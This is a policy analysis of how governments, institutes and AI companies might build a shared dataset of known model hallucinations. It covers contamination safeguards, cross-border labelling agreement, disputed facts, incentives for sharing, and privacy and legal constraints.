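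Contamination is often accidental, since developers train on huge amounts of text from the web. Bang and colleagues think contamination is one reason why TruthfulQA, an older English benchmark, has become too easy to be informative. A pool of known errors is even more exposed to contamination, because each record includes the correct answer and people will deliberately train on the pool.

If the pool is online, models that search the web can benefit without any training, because they may find the record. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools.

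The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique run of random characters that curators put into every file of test data. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a finished model can complete it. A model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on a file from the test. Failure to complete it proves little, because someone may have translated the questions or copied them into a blog post without the string. Canary strings help developers avoid training on test data by accident, but a developer who wants to train on it can delete them.

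Curators can also keep some questions secret. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a factual recall test with 2,104 questions, half of which are private. In AA-Omniscience, nine-tenths of the questions are private.

Held-out questions don't stay secret forever, because testing a model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could save the questions and look the answers up. Repeated scoring also lets a developer pick a model that did well by luck. If a team submitted 200 models, as many as in Norman and colleagues' example of the image-recognition contest, and each had a true failure rate of 10% with independent errors, the best would fail only about 7.5% of 1,000 held-out questions by luck alone. Curators would therefore have to limit how often each developer could submit a model.

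A third approach is to write new questions for every test. HalluLens starts from 5,000 Wikipedia pages, drawn equally from ten levels of difficulty. For each page, a language model writes a question about a randomly chosen section and then answers it from the text. Over three runs, the scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. When the researchers checked a sample of the reference answers, 97.2% were correct. At that rate, about 140 of the 5,000 would be wrong, which matters little for a ranking unless the mistakes favor some models.

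The published results cover models from 2024. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the questions and hallucinated in 27% of its answers, while GPT-4o declined 4% and hallucinated in 45% of its answers. GPT-4o answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with Llama's 32%, but Llama would have scored higher if the scoring had deducted a point for each wrong answer.

HalluLens also largely avoids selection bias, because nobody chose its pages for causing errors in a particular model. But Bang and colleagues go too far in calling the task "ungameable". Their code is public, so a developer could generate thousands of similar questions from the same pages and train a model on the answers. The model would then know Wikipedia better, which has some value, but its score would exaggerate its general reliability.

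This method is harder to apply to a catalogue of known errors. Curators can't regenerate the question about Kalai's birthday without asking about someone else's, which tests a different fact. But they can use each record as a pattern for new questions in each round of testing, as a tester could write one question about early voting for each state. This would show whether a model tends to make that kind of mistake, which is probably more useful to know than whether it still gets one fact wrong.

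### An open part and a secret part

The main uses of a pool, repairing models and comparing them, conflict. An engineer repairing a model needs to read the question, the wrong answer, the right answer and the evidence. Once engineers have read those records and trained a model on them, a good score on them no longer shows that the model is reliable. The full openness that Norman and colleagues want makes mistakes in a benchmark easier to find but also makes contamination more likely.

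A sensible compromise is to split the pool. Curators would publish one part in full and keep the other secret. Who would hold the secret part is a separate question. Records should be assigned to the two parts at random, so that both are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither. Records about the same fact or document should stay together, or the open part will reveal answers to the secret one. Norman and colleagues would get their practice set, but not a fully open benchmark.

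A split pool would also help show whether repairs work. A model might fail on 30% of each part before its developer trains it on the open part. If it then fails on 8% of the open part and 29% of the secret part, the training has fixed errors in the open part and little else. If the failure rate on the secret part falls to 15%, the training has probably taught the model something more general, such as when to abstain.

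Laboratories would still know the records they had contributed, so curators would have to keep scoring each model on other laboratories' records. Curators would also have to add secret questions drawn at random, for the same reason as before.

Curators would need about 3,800 held-out questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that fails on 10% of them from one that fails on 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, if the models' errors were unrelated. They would need fewer if the models shared many errors. A pool of a few hundred records could rank only models with very different failure rates.

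The secret part would also need regular replacement. Each year, curators could publish the oldest records, since developers would already have had many chances to see those questions, and replace them with new ones. Engineers would get a steady supply of errors to fix, but only after a delay. That delay would matter most for errors that are dangerous now. If several models recommend the same harmful drug combination, the curators should publish that record at once, even though this loses a test question.

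## Whether contributors in different countries can agree on what an error is

A pool of known errors is only useful if its records are correct, and people in different countries may not agree on which ones are. For example, a claim that one government considers an error can be part of another's official history. But in the cross-border trials most similar to this proposal, people mostly ran into practical problems, such as how to word a prompt, whether a translation made sense and how bad a mistake had to be to count. Those trials did not include China, so agreement would probably be harder to reach than their results suggest.

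### From submission to record

No organisation seems to have published a procedure for curating such a pool, but it is not hard to assemble one from what the trials got right and wrong. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is still in copyright, the chatbot says no, and someone submits this answer as an error.

At intake, a curator checks that the record is complete, that it contains nothing private or dangerous, and that the complaint is about a false or unsupported statement rather than, say, a rude one. This record is incomplete because the correct answer depends on the country, and the submitter has not named one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI models in which Canadian reviewers encountered the same poem. A prompt about copying Eliot's work could not test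 for copyright violation in Canada, where his copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after his death. In a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death, the chatbot's answer would be wrong until 2036.

The curator then looks for duplicates. Two reports of the same question in the same language can share one record. Translations should stay separate but linked, because a model may answer correctly in English and wrongly in Korean. Vij and colleagues looked at cases where an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts. Over 80% of these cases came from real differences between the answers, not from the reviewers' subjectivity.

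Next, a second team, preferably in another country, reruns the prompt several times. If the error never comes back, the original report may still be true, since the error may be rare or the company may have changed the model. The curators should keep the record but mark it as unconfirmed.

Someone also has to write the reference answer and attach evidence that a stranger can check. The Eliot question needs one answer per country, each citing the relevant law.

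At least two people who can read the language then label the chatbot's answer independently. They should not know which company made the model, which country sent the record or what verdict an automatic judge gave. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after feedback on one exercise, the institutes that ran the joint tests kept the automatic verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet in the next.

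If the labellers disagree, a third person decides and writes down the reason. If one labeller misread the question, the third person can overrule them. If both read it correctly and still disagree, they have probably found a fault in the question or the rules, and the curators should fix it before accepting more records of that kind.

Finally, the curators date the reference answer and set a day to recheck it. When an answer expires, they should stop using the question in tests but keep the record, which still shows what the model said at the time.

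### How to measure agreement

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two labellers give the same verdict. It flatters them when most of the answers are fine, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected if each labeller had given the same number of "error" verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

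Say that a labeller in Ottawa and a labeller in Nairobi each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Nairobi: error | Nairobi: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa: error | 10 | 5 |
| Ottawa: no error | 5 | 80 |

Suppose two contributors agree on 90 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each calls 15% of the answers errors, so by chance they would both say "error" 0.15 × 0.15 of the time and both say "no error" 0.85 × 0.85 of the time, which adds up to 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each had called half the answers errors and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

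This makes published agreement rates hard to interpret on their own. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates agreed 93.5% of the time on whether cited works existed. Kappa would be 0.64 if each had rejected 10% of the citations and 0.86 if each had rejected 40%.

Unlike the items in most test sets, nearly everything people submit to a catalogue will be a real error. Two labellers might each confirm 95 of 100 submissions and agree on 94 of the 100, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.37. Curators could address this by mixing correct answers into the submissions, which would also expose labellers who confirm everything out of habit.

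The organisers of an international pool need to calculate kappa separately for pairs of labellers in the same country and pairs in different countries. If labellers agree with people in their own country but not with people in others, adding rules is unlikely to help much, because they are probably applying the same rules to different beliefs about the facts. If they also disagree within their own country, the rules are more likely to be the problem. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for hallucinations.

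It would also help to know who the labellers are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for documenting annotators' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter more in a shared dataset than in most research, since many of the people best qualified to label a company's errors will work for the company or its rivals.

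### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a proof of concept and acknowledges that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

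One of the tests, SQuAD2.0, measures something very close to faithfulness errors. It asks questions about supplied passages, including some that the passage does not answer, and a model that answers those anyway has made something up. The institutes scored the model with F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Institute | Worked examples in prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
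|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The three governments were friendly and their experts met every week, but their results for one model still differed by more than nine points. They agreed on what the passages said, but the Americans had spent longer on their prompt.

The institutes' scores also differed by more than five points on a test of school mathematics, but the cause was easier to fix. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. Once they corrected this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score of 96.4%.

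They could not debug the SQuAD2.0 gap in this way because nothing was broken. Instead, they discussed the trade-offs between prompts and reported a range of results. Contributors to a shared pool would face the same problem with each record. Britain might report that a model invented an answer to a question about a passage, the United States might report that it did not, and both could be right because they used different prompts. If the record gave only the question and the passage, it would seem false to whoever had the better prompt.

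For the next exercise, members agreed in advance on prompts for part of the testing, which saved time later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also calls for more detailed grading rubrics. Members had written annotation guides and discussed the criteria at length, but reviewers still found room for interpretation, even within a single language.

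That exercise covered ten languages and was about safeguards, such as whether a model would help with a crime. Reviewers flagged hallucinations only in passing, and noticed more of them in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They also sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, so a few apparent disagreements between countries will be due to inconsistency by individual reviewers.

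In the third exercise, annotators labelled hallucinations directly, marking any tools or task details that the models invented. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with simulated tools in nine languages. The annotators judged at least 89% of outputs free of hallucination in every group that Seah and colleagues report. Because hallucinations were marked so rarely, two annotators who each marked 11% of outputs at random would still agree 80% of the time.

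The annotators also differed in how readily they chose "not applicable" on the main question of whether an agent had behaved safely, and some forced every case into a pass or a fail. Seah and colleagues left out the "not applicable" cases when they compared the annotators with automatic judges. This was reasonable because the judges did not have that option, but an annotator who sets aside the hard cases will make a judge look better than it is.

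Automatic judges, which curators of a large pool would be tempted to use for labelling, have often disagreed with people. In the ten-language exercise, the automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the agent exercise, one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. These verdicts were about safety, and judges might do better on plain facts. But the Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers complained that the judge was overconfident about what was fictional, for example when the model quoted an unfamiliar poem that it might have made up.

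Judges can also be biased against a whole language. Both judges in the agent exercise were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. If the same happened with hallucinations, a pool that relied on these judges would overstate models' errors in Chinese, and Chinese contributors would be right to object.

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it published best-practice guidance on running evaluations, tracking their results and debugging them (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States, but not China.

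### Why translated questions mislead

The easiest way to build a multilingual pool is to translate everyone's records into everyone else's language, but Vij and colleagues' exercise ran into problems with this approach. Members translated over 6,000 prompts, often by machine first, and native speakers checked the results. Machine translations into Cantonese repeatedly slipped into Mandarin, and a Canadian reviewer had to rewrite much of the text. Other prompts kept their English names or referred to Japanese celebrities.

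One Telugu prompt asked whether a Ryuichi Kamino of Yokohama was the parent of someone called Mika. The model replied in Telugu that the translator could barely follow, describing Kamino as a film star born in 1984. It then switched to English and claimed that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik.

It would be hard to say how many errors that is, or which ones a curator in another country should try to reproduce. The prompt is also a strange thing to ask in Telugu. A developer who collected a thousand such failures would learn that the model is bad at Telugu, but little about what it gets wrong when people in Hyderabad ask about their own lives.

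The way a test is translated can also distort comparisons between languages. In the 2024 pilot, the American institute tested Llama 3.1's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples of reasoning in the prompts were all in English. The institutes thought that examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently, so some of the gap may have come from the test.

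It would be better for contributors to write records in their own languages about things that people in their countries actually ask. Nobody could then compare error rates across languages, because the Korean questions might be harder than the Telugu ones. That loss seems acceptable, since translated questions do not guarantee a fair comparison either. Vij and colleagues doubt that prompts in different languages can be made fully equivalent, even by rewriting them all from scratch.

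### Twenty-two newsrooms

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a trial closer to everyday use. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, and the assistants answered them in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists, who didn't know which assistant had written each answer, rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

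They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, with significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant inaccuracies, including garbled quotations, in 20%. The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier, and the share of answers in which it found a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rates mostly describe older ones.

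The 45% includes answers that gave no links or left out important context, even if they said nothing false, so it is not a hallucination rate. Gemini did by far the worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. But it did best on factual accuracy, leaving quotations aside. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of its 675 answers, or 14%, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Two contributors could therefore draw opposite conclusions about Gemini from the same answers if one counted unsupported citations and the other counted only false facts.

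The results also varied widely between newsrooms. One broadcaster found significant issues in 26% of the answers it checked, and another in 67%. For accuracy issues alone, the range was 8% to 40%. Each newsroom rated about 120 answers. If the true rate of significant issues had been 45% everywhere, most newsrooms would have found a rate between roughly 36% and 54%, so chance alone does not explain the full range.

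The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter. To keep the ratings consistent, the broadcasters gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues", and defined a significant inaccuracy as one that could materially mislead the reader. They still thought differences in interpretation probably explained part of the variation. Nobody can say how large a part, because each newsroom rated only its own answers and the methodology gives no figure for agreement between journalists.

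The broadcasters could have tested whether they agreed on what an error is with fairly little effort. ARD and ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland all worked in German and could have swapped 50 answers each. The BBC, NPR and Canada's CBC could have done the same in English.

The quality checks also seem to have been better at removing false accusations than at finding missed errors. Project teams reviewed every issue that a journalist had called significant, to see whether the evidence supported it, but answers that journalists had passed apparently received less scrutiny. This bias is sensible for a catalogue, because listing a correct answer would embarrass its curators more than missing a wrong one, but it makes the checks poorly suited to measuring how often assistants err.

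The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, a rule worth copying exactly. One of their questions was "Who is the Pope?", and the right answer had changed only a few weeks earlier.

The broadcasters also used the hundreds of errors they had collected to build a shared taxonomy. The EBU and BBC toolkit covers much more than hallucinations, including inappropriate tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions. A pool would need only the parts about facts and sources, but it is encouraging that 22 organisations could agree on a list.

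### What general curators may miss

Even a curator who speaks the language may not know the subject. The AI Hallucinations Project, run by a small team at the City University of New York, documents more than 150 errors that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude made about Black American and Puerto Rican history in the 19th and 20th centuries. Each entry gives the prompt, the model, its answer and a correction with an archival source, so the collection is rather like a small pooled catalogue. Sources include the Center for Puerto Rican Studies and the Schomburg Center, a research library on Black history and culture in Harlem.

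These are errors in English about American history, so any American fact-checker could in principle have found them, but only by suspecting that something was wrong and knowing which archive to try. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the 150 a general curator would have missed, but the number could easily be large. Sorting contributors by country would not solve this, because an American institute has no more reason than a Chinese one to employ a specialist in Puerto Rican history.

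Checking took a long time even at this scale. Three team members shared the first round of fact-checking, and the research lead then rechecked everything. The developer could not finish the charts or the searchable database until both rounds were done. Letting one person make the final decision makes the labels more consistent, but outsiders cannot tell whether another historian would have agreed.

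The project's seven types of error include invented figures, misattributions and wrong dates, but also "erasure by omission", which would not fit into the pool. A list of a labor movement's leaders that leaves out all the Puerto Rican ones may contain no false statements. The broadcasters also took omissions seriously. Copilot's answer to Italy's Rai about the operation to recover a sunken yacht did not mention that a diver had died in the preparations, and journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of all answers.

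A shared hallucination dataset should probably still exclude omissions. Every short answer leaves something out, and labellers who already disagree about what is false would disagree much more about which omissions count as errors. But this rule most disadvantages people whom history books already tend to leave out.

### Borders, massacres and censorship

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found that both countries are concerned about the reliability of AI systems. They also cite earlier work that found the two countries have different standards for moderating content, in line with their different political priorities. So both governments can want reliable models and still disagree about what a reliable model would output.

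Some disputes are about status, such as who owns Kashmir. Others are about past events, such as how many people Japanese troops killed in Nanjing in 1937 and 1938. Historians disagree about the number, and the Chinese government has an official figure of 300,000. Some facts are not seriously in doubt, but a state forbids people to discuss them. For example, a reviewer in Beijing could not safely confirm that soldiers killed civilians there in June 1989.

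The simplest policy is to exclude all disputed records. Most of the errors in this field concern things like birthdays, court cases and software packages, so the pool would lose few records, but those would be on the subjects where governments have most reason to mislead people. Somebody also has to decide what counts as disputed. If any member can veto a record, a government can remove an embarrassing error by objecting to it.

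Curators could record several reference answers rather than one. This works quite well for borders, especially if they also change the question. India and Pakistan do not agree on who owns Kashmir, but they could agree that both claim it, and an answer that denied this would be wrong in either country.

Accepting every government's answer works less well for a disputed death toll, because a model can then pass by telling each user what that user's government says. Broadcasters came across something similar when ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told Belgium's VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The prompts had asked for each broadcaster's own sources, which may explain the difference. A government could also turn any awkward fact into a disputed one by submitting its own answer. The curators would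 therefore have to demand evidence for each answer, which would again require them to judge history.

The remaining option is to keep only faithfulness errors. The curators supply a text, and the labellers decide whether the model reported it correctly. If the text is a Chinese government paper on Nanjing and the question is what death toll it states, labellers in Beijing, Tokyo and Washington can all check the answer against it without agreeing on what happened in Nanjing.

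This is the best way to begin a pool that includes both China and the United States, but it would exclude the errors about Kalai's birthday, the invented software packages and everything in the New York collection. It would also exclude errors about local courts and customs, where foreign partners are most useful.

Labellers can still disagree when they are given a source text to check against. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to ChatGPT's source, researchers had recorded 219 events but investigated only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A hurried labeller would see the right numbers and pass the answer, although it gives the proportion as 25 out of 219 instead of 25 out of 29.

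Censorship is the hardest case, and none of these policies deals with it properly. A model that refuses to discuss June 1989 has abstained rather than hallucinated, and one that says only that students protested in Beijing that spring has made a true statement. The New York team would call the second response erasure by omission, but a pool that counted omissions as errors would very probably lose its Chinese members.

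A workable pool would probably score models only on faithfulness errors and undisputed facts, and keep disputed facts in a separate, unscored list with each side's answer and evidence. The curators should publish how many records they have excluded, on what subjects and at whose request. A newspaper or a school might want to see this information before relying on the scores, though a hospital choosing a model could ignore it.

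## Whether companies and governments would share, and on what terms

Outsiders already collect many AI failures with little help from the companies whose models failed. Journalists report them, judges criticize them in rulings, and volunteers and researchers post the cases online. But these collections contain little of the information an engineer needs to reproduce an error. The companies have most of those details but little reason to publish them.

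### What outsiders have collected

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, went online in 2020 and held well over 1,000 incidents by 2026. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors then decide whether it describes harm or near harm from an AI system and whether it belongs with an incident already listed.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, relies more on software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news from around the world and sorts the stories with language models, and it has produced thousands of entries. This method is cheap and has broad coverage, but the models can make mistakes in sorting. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries could fit together. Its designers focused on harm, so it is better suited to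 describing what happened to people than to recording the details of a prompt.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the closest existing collection to a shared dataset of known hallucinations. His database lists court cases in which someone relied on material invented by an AI model, usually citations. It held more than 500 cases at the start of 2026. Charlotin works from judicial decisions, so a judge has normally already examined the citation, which is better checking than most error records will get. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers in London, also keeps a tracker. Adding the two totals would probably count some cases twice.

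None of these collections can show how often models err. The number of cases in Charlotin's database depends roughly on

filings × share written with AI × errors per filing × share of errors that a court notices and reports

and only the product is visible. If twice as many lawyers used chatbots and the chatbots made half as many errors, the count would stay the same. If judges became more suspicious, it would rise although nothing else had changed. The OECD's count also depends on what newspapers find interesting, and a chatbot that invents a court case was bigger news in 2023 than it is now.

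The court cases are also hard to turn into error records. A judgment normally names the lawyer and the invented case, but often not the model, and almost never the prompt. Curators could still ask current models to summarise each invented case and see which models treat it as real. That tests something slightly different from the original error, but it doesn't require the lawyer's help.

### Why a company would keep quiet

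AI companies often publish hallucination rates when they release a model. They rarely publish the errors behind those rates, because competitors could quote them to customers, regulators could ask why the company had not fixed them, and people the model had harmed could use them in court.

Sharing known errors exposes companies to some legal risk, though the risk is easy to exaggerate. In 2025 a judge in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings and did not believe it, and partly because Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. If OpenAI had already listed that accusation in a catalogue of known errors and left the model unchanged, it would have been harder for the company to win on the question of fault.

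Keeping errors private doesn't fully protect a company, because courts can demand evidence. In a copyright case, a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A shared catalogue would still make a claimant's work easier, because the errors would already be labelled, with the evidence attached, and the claimant wouldn't have to search for them.

A company that contributes nothing, meanwhile, can still use what others contribute. Suppose five laboratories each hold 1,000 checked records, a fifth of the records from other laboratories are useful to any one of them, and a useful record is worth $50. Each laboratory would gain

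4 × 1,000 × 0.2 × $50 = $40,000

from the other four. If lawyers and engineers spend $15,000 preparing a laboratory's own records for release, a contributor comes out $25,000 ahead and a company that only reads comes out $40,000 ahead. Every company therefore does better by withholding, whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way the pool is empty.

If only contributors can use the pool, the choice becomes one between gaining $25,000 and gaining nothing. That is reason enough to contribute if preparation is the only cost. But if contributing also creates a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million, the expected cost rises by $50,000 and the sensible choice is to stay out. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a pool needs both a rule against free riding and some legal protection.

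A members-only rule also gives members an incentive to submit worthless records to keep their access. To discourage this, the curators could give credit only for records on which another member's model also fails. Two laboratories that tested equally hard would then earn about the same credit. Publishing each member's score on the pooled records would undo much of this, because the company that disclosed the most failures would look worst.

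### What pilots and programmers do

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the danger, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

The American aviation regulator wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but it could also suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator does not use them to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes, and a pilot who broke a rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. NASA warns that the reports cannot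 be used to measure how often anything happens, because people choose whether to send them.

This is the best precedent for a pool of hallucinations, though anonymity works less well for models than for pilots. A report about a confusing approach is just as useful without the pilot's name. An error record without the model's name still gives other laboratories a prompt to try, which is what most of them want, but nobody can confirm the original error. Anyone could also guess the source fairly easily by running the prompt on every model on the market. In the financial test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both failed 27 of the same passages, so an anonymous record about one of those could have come from either company. A record about one of the 16 passages that only one model failed would reveal its source, at least if those two models were the only candidates.

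The protection also suits pilots better than AI companies. Pilots mostly fear losing their licences, whereas an AI company fears losing sales and weakening its position in court, and a regulator's promise does nothing about either. Airlines are a closer comparison. Many of them send safety data to a shared American programme, for which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identities and looks for common hazards. But airlines have an unusually strong reason to cooperate because a crash at one frightens passengers at all of them, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a competitor's chatbot invents a citation.

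Software companies have a custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. The maker isn't caught by surprise, and the public still learns of the flaw eventually. A public numbering system, CVE, lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name.

The deadline used for security flaws transfers badly to hallucinations. A programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, and users can check that the fix works. Stopping a model from giving one wrong birthday may not stop it from giving another. It would make more sense to keep the deadline for errors that could hurt someone soon. The numbering would transfer very well, because it would help laboratories avoid duplicate work when they describe the same invented software package differently.

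### A clearing house, and protection for the people who use it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adapts these customs to AI. It proposes that researchers report flaws in a standard format, that companies accept reports about more than security, and that a central body pass each report to everyone it may concern. The central body matters most for a shared pool, because a flaw found in one company's model may also exist in other companies' models, and the researcher would otherwise have to work out whom to tell at each company.

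They also want legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that finds flaws, and a company can close the account of anyone who does it. A promise not to sue or suspend researchers acting in good faith would remove that threat with almost no burden on the company.

Their proposal partly avoids the problem of reluctant companies because outsiders supply the reports, but the records are less complete. An outside researcher can note the prompt, the answer and the date, but may not know which version of the model answered or what standing instructions the company had given it. Companies would have to supply those details, so the proposal still needs their cooperation, though it asks less of them than reporting their own models' hallucinations would.

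The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A private person could still sue over a false statement that the record repeats, and a privacy regulator could still ask why the record names a patient.

Members of Congress have proposed something similar for the federal government. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a public database of voluntarily reported AI safety and security incidents. A House bill that year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had the standards agency NIST add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities. Congress passed neither bill that year. Both were mainly about security, so a database built on them might have accepted reports of a model inventing a software package, but probably not reports of it inventing a person's birthday.

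A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Ordinary hallucinations fall far below that threshold. Requiring developers to report every one would be impractical, since a popular chatbot may produce thousands an hour.

The US federal government opened a clearing house in July 2026 for flaws in software rather than in AI models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes how it coordinates the discovery, checking and repair of these flaws with the help of AI. Participation is voluntary, and the Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks and other financial institutions. Its creation shows that the government can set up such a body quickly under existing powers when it thinks the danger is serious.

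GOLD EAGLE's legal basis was less secure. K&L Gates noted in July that Congress had authorised the main legal protections for sharing cybersecurity information only until 30 September 2026. Those protections come from a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. A company that shared records of invented citations could not rely on that law, since the records do not concern cyber threats. The pool would need either its own law or contracts among its members, though contracts could not stop outsiders from suing.

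### Other people's data

People paste medical letters, contracts and messages about family quarrels into chatbots, so the source document in a faithfulness error often belongs to someone who never agreed to share it.

Removing names helps, but may not be enough, since a rare illness and a small town can identify a patient. Removing details can also make the error disappear, because a model may behave differently when the text changes. The curators could instead write a fictional letter with the same structure and check whether the model makes the same mistake. They can share the fictional letter freely if it does, but otherwise the original record has to stay with the organization that holds it.

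False statements about real people are harder to disguise. In 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also hide other information. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. A shared dataset that included the true date to prove the error would store more of the complainant's personal data.

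noyb's second case was much worse. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and spent time in prison for it. He had done neither, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number of children. noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in 2025. An error record of this answer would mark the accusation as false, but it would also put the man's name beside the word "murdered" in a file meant for wide circulation. A model trained carelessly on that file might even learn the accusation from it.

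Records that name a real person are better kept with a trusted holder who runs the test and never publishes the names. Curators could instead replace the person with an invented one, but that would probably make the question too easy, because Fan and colleagues found that models abstain more often on invented things than on obscure real ones.

Terms of service create a smaller problem. OpenAI lets users own ChatGPT's answers but forbids them to use the answers to develop competing models, and this includes the wrong answers in an error record. Using a wrong answer to test another model seems harmless, but a rival that used it in preference training, as the answer to avoid, might well break the terms. Each member could solve this with a short licence that lets the others use the records it contributes for testing and repair. Outsiders who collect errors have no right to grant that licence.

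Sending records between the United States and China adds another set of rules, though most records would be unaffected. Under a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025, Americans may not sell or license certain personal data in bulk to buyers in China. The threshold for health and financial data is 10,000 people, and the rule still applies if the names are removed. A lawyer would have to determine whether exchanging records without payment counts as a commercial transaction.

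China's threshold for health data is also 10,000 people. Under rules from 2024, a company that sends sensitive personal information about that many people abroad within a year needs a government security assessment. Below that number, it generally needs a standard contract or a certificate. It can send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people without either. Data that the authorities class as "important" needs an assessment regardless of how many people it covers, and the electricity company's list of substations might fall into that class.

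A pool of 5,000 errors about court cases, geography and software would face few of these obstacles in either country, while 300 patient files would need lawyers in both. The software records might still cause difficulty, because Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people from giving details of security flaws that are not yet public to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese engineer would probably be reluctant to share an invented package name in case it counted as a security flaw.

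Companies can also face conflicting demands from governments. Martin, in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*, reports on an American advisory about Chinese decrees that threaten to seize firms' Chinese assets if they comply with certain foreign regulations and export controls. The advisory is not about AI errors, but a multinational that stopped sending records to a Chinese partner on Washington's orders would have to check whether the decrees applied to it.

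Publishing everything would reduce the export control problem, because American controls generally do not apply to information that anyone can freely obtain. A public catalogue therefore raises fewer questions than a private exchange with a laboratory in Hangzhou. But publication makes it harder to comply with privacy law, because it discloses any personal data in the catalogue to everyone.

### Who would see what

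The members could publish the records, give them to a trusted holder, or keep them at home and test one another's models on them.

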